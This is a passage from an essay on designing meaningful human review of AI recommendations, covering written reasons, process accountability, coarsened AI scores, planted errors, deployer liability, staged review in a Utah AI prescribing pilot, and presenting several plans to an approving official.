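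An official can't draft a whole closure plan before she reads the machine's, but she could first write down how far she thinks patients can reasonably travel and what would make her refuse a plan. A plan that counted one bus a day as good access would then conflict with what she had written. That this would help is a guess, since the trial used a much simpler task.

Written reasons are another common safeguard, but much depends on which decisions require them. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they overruled the recommendation, and Green notes that other policies impose the same requirement. In the earlier illustration, the official's blame for approving a bad plan fell by *s*, and her blame for rejecting a good one rose by *d*. Let *r* be the trouble of writing reasons for a refusal, measured in the same units as blame. She now rejects a plan only if the probability that it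 is bad satisfies

*p* > (1 + *d* + *r*) / (2 + *d* − *s*).

With *s* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.125, an *r* of 0.1 raises the threshold from 58 to 64 per cent. If giving reasons for approval is just as much trouble, the two costs cancel and the threshold returns to 58 per cent. An employer who wants reasons should therefore ask for them for approvals as well as refusals.

Beck and colleagues found that extra work discourages corrections, which fits this reasoning. But their participants had to supply a number rather than explain a decision, and the experiment did not test whether writing reasons for an approval makes people read more carefully.

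Officials who must give reasons for approving a plan might not write the reasons themselves. McClune cites a report by 404 Media that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to read users' prompts and grade the AI's answers, which was the work they were hired to do. An official in a hurry could likewise ask the system that wrote her plan to explain why she approved it, and her file would then contain full, persuasive reasons that she had never considered.

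### Answering for the process

An employer can hold an official who approves a plan accountable for how she reviewed it instead of how it turned out. She would have to show that she had checked the travel times and considered the objections, even if the plan succeeded. If she had, she would not be at fault merely because a patient later came to harm. This should weaken the pressure to agree with the machine, because blame would no longer depend on whether its recommendation turned out to be right.

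Psychological research gives this idea some support. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the evidence and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who care more about how they decide than what they decide. An official who knows that her minister wants the smaller clinic closed can satisfy the minister by recommending the closure, without thinking the choice through.

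Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that participants were less likely to rely too heavily on automated advice when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that accountability can keep people checking the advice. The experiment doesn't show that accountability for the process would work better, because participants answered for their results.

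The employer also has to choose which parts of the process to reward. Time spent is easy to record but is a poor guide to accuracy. An official who must spend two hours on every plan may spend them on the summary. The employer would do better to hold her accountable for specific checks known to reveal mistakes, such as comparing the plan's travel times with a current bus timetable.

### Coarser signals

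Designers can also change how much of the AI's output the person sees. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who reviewed simplified versions of real loan applications. They earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan the borrower repaid on time or refused one the borrower didn't. Some had no AI help, others saw an AI's exact score for each application, and the rest saw only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70 per cent.

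The cut-off of 50 per cent worked best. Participants who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7 per cent faster than those who saw the exact score.

People did better with less information, and a loan decision shows how this can happen. Suppose the AI puts the chance of repayment at 55 per cent. Approving the loan is the better choice, but an officer who gives the score too little weight may refuse because of a vague doubt about the applicant. If she learns only that the score is above 50 per cent, she has to treat the loan like all the others above 50, most of which are much safer, so she is more likely to approve it. She can't tell a score of 55 from one of 95, but this matters little if she should approve both.

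The experiment favoured deference. The specialists' own reading of an application added nothing to the information the AI already had, so someone who used all the information perfectly would have followed the AI every time. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that the best cut-off closed 40 per cent of the gap between the people who saw exact scores and this perfect decision-maker. If 4 points is 40 per cent of the gap, specialists with that cut-off were still about 6 points less accurate than if they had never overruled the AI.

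A coarse signal made people defer more to a system whose advice was worth following. It might also make a bad system harder to catch, because an approver who sees only "above 50 per cent" can't tell a marginal case from a clear one. McLaughlin and Spiess were worried about people who follow recommendations too readily, so they proposed nearly the opposite design, in which the algorithm gives a neutral answer when it is uncertain. Before choosing between the two designs, an employer needs to know whether its staff follow recommendations too readily or not readily enough.

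They may not all make the same one. Men gained nearly four times as much from the AI as women, although both did equally well without it, and people with less industry experience gained more than those with a lot. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that giving each specialist a cut-off based on past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points on average. That figure comes from a statistical model, and they did not report a trial of these cut-offs.

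The official can't use this design for her main decision, because no one can calculate the probability that a clinic deserves to close. It might help with a factual part of the plan, such as whether a particular group of patients is likely to miss appointments.

### Planted errors

Reviewers who rarely see a mistake have little reason to look for one. In the earlier example, a reviewer needed a reward of $5,000 per flaw when only one plan in 100 was flawed. If her employer added ten deliberately flawed plans to every 100 real ones, 11 plans in 110 would be flawed, or one in ten, and a reward of $500 per flaw would be enough. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then shows the screener whether she spotted them.

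Planted errors also let an employer estimate the share of bad plans a reviewer rejects, which is rarely possible with real errors. The estimate is rough at first, since a reviewer who catches eight of ten planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure how well people review, so there is less evidence that such errors keep reviewers alert. In a study by Beck and colleagues, seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make participants better at judging later ones, although three errors in one sitting may be too few to form a habit.

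Such a programme would also train people to find the errors its designers thought of. Wrong digits are easy to plant, and reviewers already catch most of them. A more useful test would give the official a plan that measured harm by average travel time, without pointing this out, and see whether she noticed that this measure ignored patients with nowhere else to go. The employer would need a reliable way to withdraw the plan if she signed it.

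### Making the deployer pay

In the AI Act, the *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system, which in the official's case is her health authority. (In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the deployer was the company that made the AI available.) The authority decides how many plans she reviews and how long she has for each. If a court makes the authority pay for the harm, it has a reason to give her enough time.

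Suppose one plan in 100 would cause £100,000 of harm, and a proper review costs £400 and catches half of the bad plans. On average, each review prevents £500 of harm (0.01 × 0.5 × £100,000), which is more than it costs, so an authority that had to pay for all the harm would want the reviews. If it paid for only a third, which was Tesla's share of the fault in the Miami case, each review would save it about £167, and letting the official sign without reading would be cheaper.

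Deployer liability should also reduce scapegoating, as long as the authority doesn't dismiss the official after each payment. But she might become less attentive, since the authority now pays for her mistakes. None of the experiments on AI-assisted review described here varied who would pay for an error, so the case for deployer liability rests on reasoning like this.

The Dutch regulator instead fined Uber for the missing review itself, without waiting for a court to add up the harm to each driver. This lets a regulator act sooner, but a company that fears only this kind of fine may buy the cheapest review that satisfies the regulator.

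### Review that loosens in stages

Human review of a system can change over time. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of skin products, without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

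This schedule concentrates doctors' time on the period when they know least about the system, and spares them from approving thousands of sound prescriptions one by one. But the physician approves prescriptions only for the first 100 patients. After that she audits them, so she can discover a pattern of mistakes but can't prevent the first one. Under the ICO's draft guidance, neither later review nor sampling would count as meaningful human involvement. A British version of the pilot would probably have to call its later stages automated, which would be accurate, and provide the safeguards that the law requires.

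A hundred patients is also a small sample. If 1 per cent of prescriptions were wrong, the physician would have a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no mistakes in the first 100, even if she recognised every one. If she caught only 31 per cent of mistakes, the rate at which Beck and colleagues' participants noticed broken rules, that chance would rise to 73 per cent. Over 500 patients, a perfect reviewer would almost certainly find at least one mistake, but some patients would already have used the wrong treatment by then.

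Acne is a sensible place to try this because treatments are limited and cases are plentiful. The pilot is too recent to show whether the schedule catches problems in time. The official could not use the schedule when deciding whether to close a clinic, because she will not make that decision 100 times and a closure is hard to reverse after a bad review.

### One plan or several

None of these designs requires giving the approver more than one plan. She may review that plan carefully and still not see the trade-off behind it. Suppose the official received three plans instead. One closes the smaller clinic, another closes the larger, and a third closes the smaller and cuts the larger one's hours to pay for a minibus. She could see who loses under each plan, and she would have to decide whose loss to accept. Chiodo and colleagues would call this a real query.

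Choosing among several options would be harder than approving a single plan, and Steffel and Williams found that people delegate hard choices more often than easy ones. An official with three painful options may ask the system which it recommends and sign that one. She would then have done more work only to approve a single plan, and the file would make it look as though she had chosen it herself.

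However, if she sees only one plan, the critic systems have already made the hard choice by discarding the alternatives, and she has delegated it without noticing. If she sees three plans and asks the system to choose, she at least knows that she is delegating, and she could still send the decision to a panel or a minister instead. This seems better, although her patients gain nothing if she signs the same plan.

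The experiments can't show how often she would hand the choice back. Steffel and Williams compared easy choices with hard ones, and everyone could see the options. They did not compare people given one finished proposal with people given several. Most participants kept even the difficult decisions, so the risk may be modest, though they were not choosing which patients would lose their clinic.

Some ways of presenting the plans should reduce the problem. Offering a few plans is probably better than offering many, since people were somewhat more inclined to delegate a choice among 25 jelly beans than among five. Each plan should also be one that a reasonable person might pick. A list of one good plan and two absurd ones makes the decision easy only because someone else has already made it. The shortlist in the liver transplant study avoided this problem.

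The system could also ask the official about her priorities before drafting anything. Chiodo and colleagues point out that answering 20 yes-or-no questions is much more practical than choosing from a list of the more than one million possible combinations of answers. The official might say how long a journey she would accept for a patient without a car, and whether she would shorten opening hours to avoid longer journeys. This divides the hard choice into smaller ones. She would need a chance to revise her answers, because a 40-minute limit may look reasonable until she sees which villages fall outside it.

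Finally, she could mark the plan she prefers before the system shows its recommendation. This might discourage her from handing the plans back, since Dykstra and colleagues found that people gave up control less often when they had to name their own choice anyway. But that experiment was about investments, and recording a first answer did not stop the physicians in the heart-sound trial from abandoning it.

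An official may have another reason to prefer a single plan. If people blame whoever knew what would happen and seemed free to prevent it, an official who picks from three plans will find it harder to say that the system left her no alternative. Researchers could study both effects by giving some approvers one plan, others three, and a last group three with a recommendation. They would record how often approvers noticed a plan whose priorities differed from their own and how often approvers left the choice to the machine, then ask observers whom they blamed when the plan failed.
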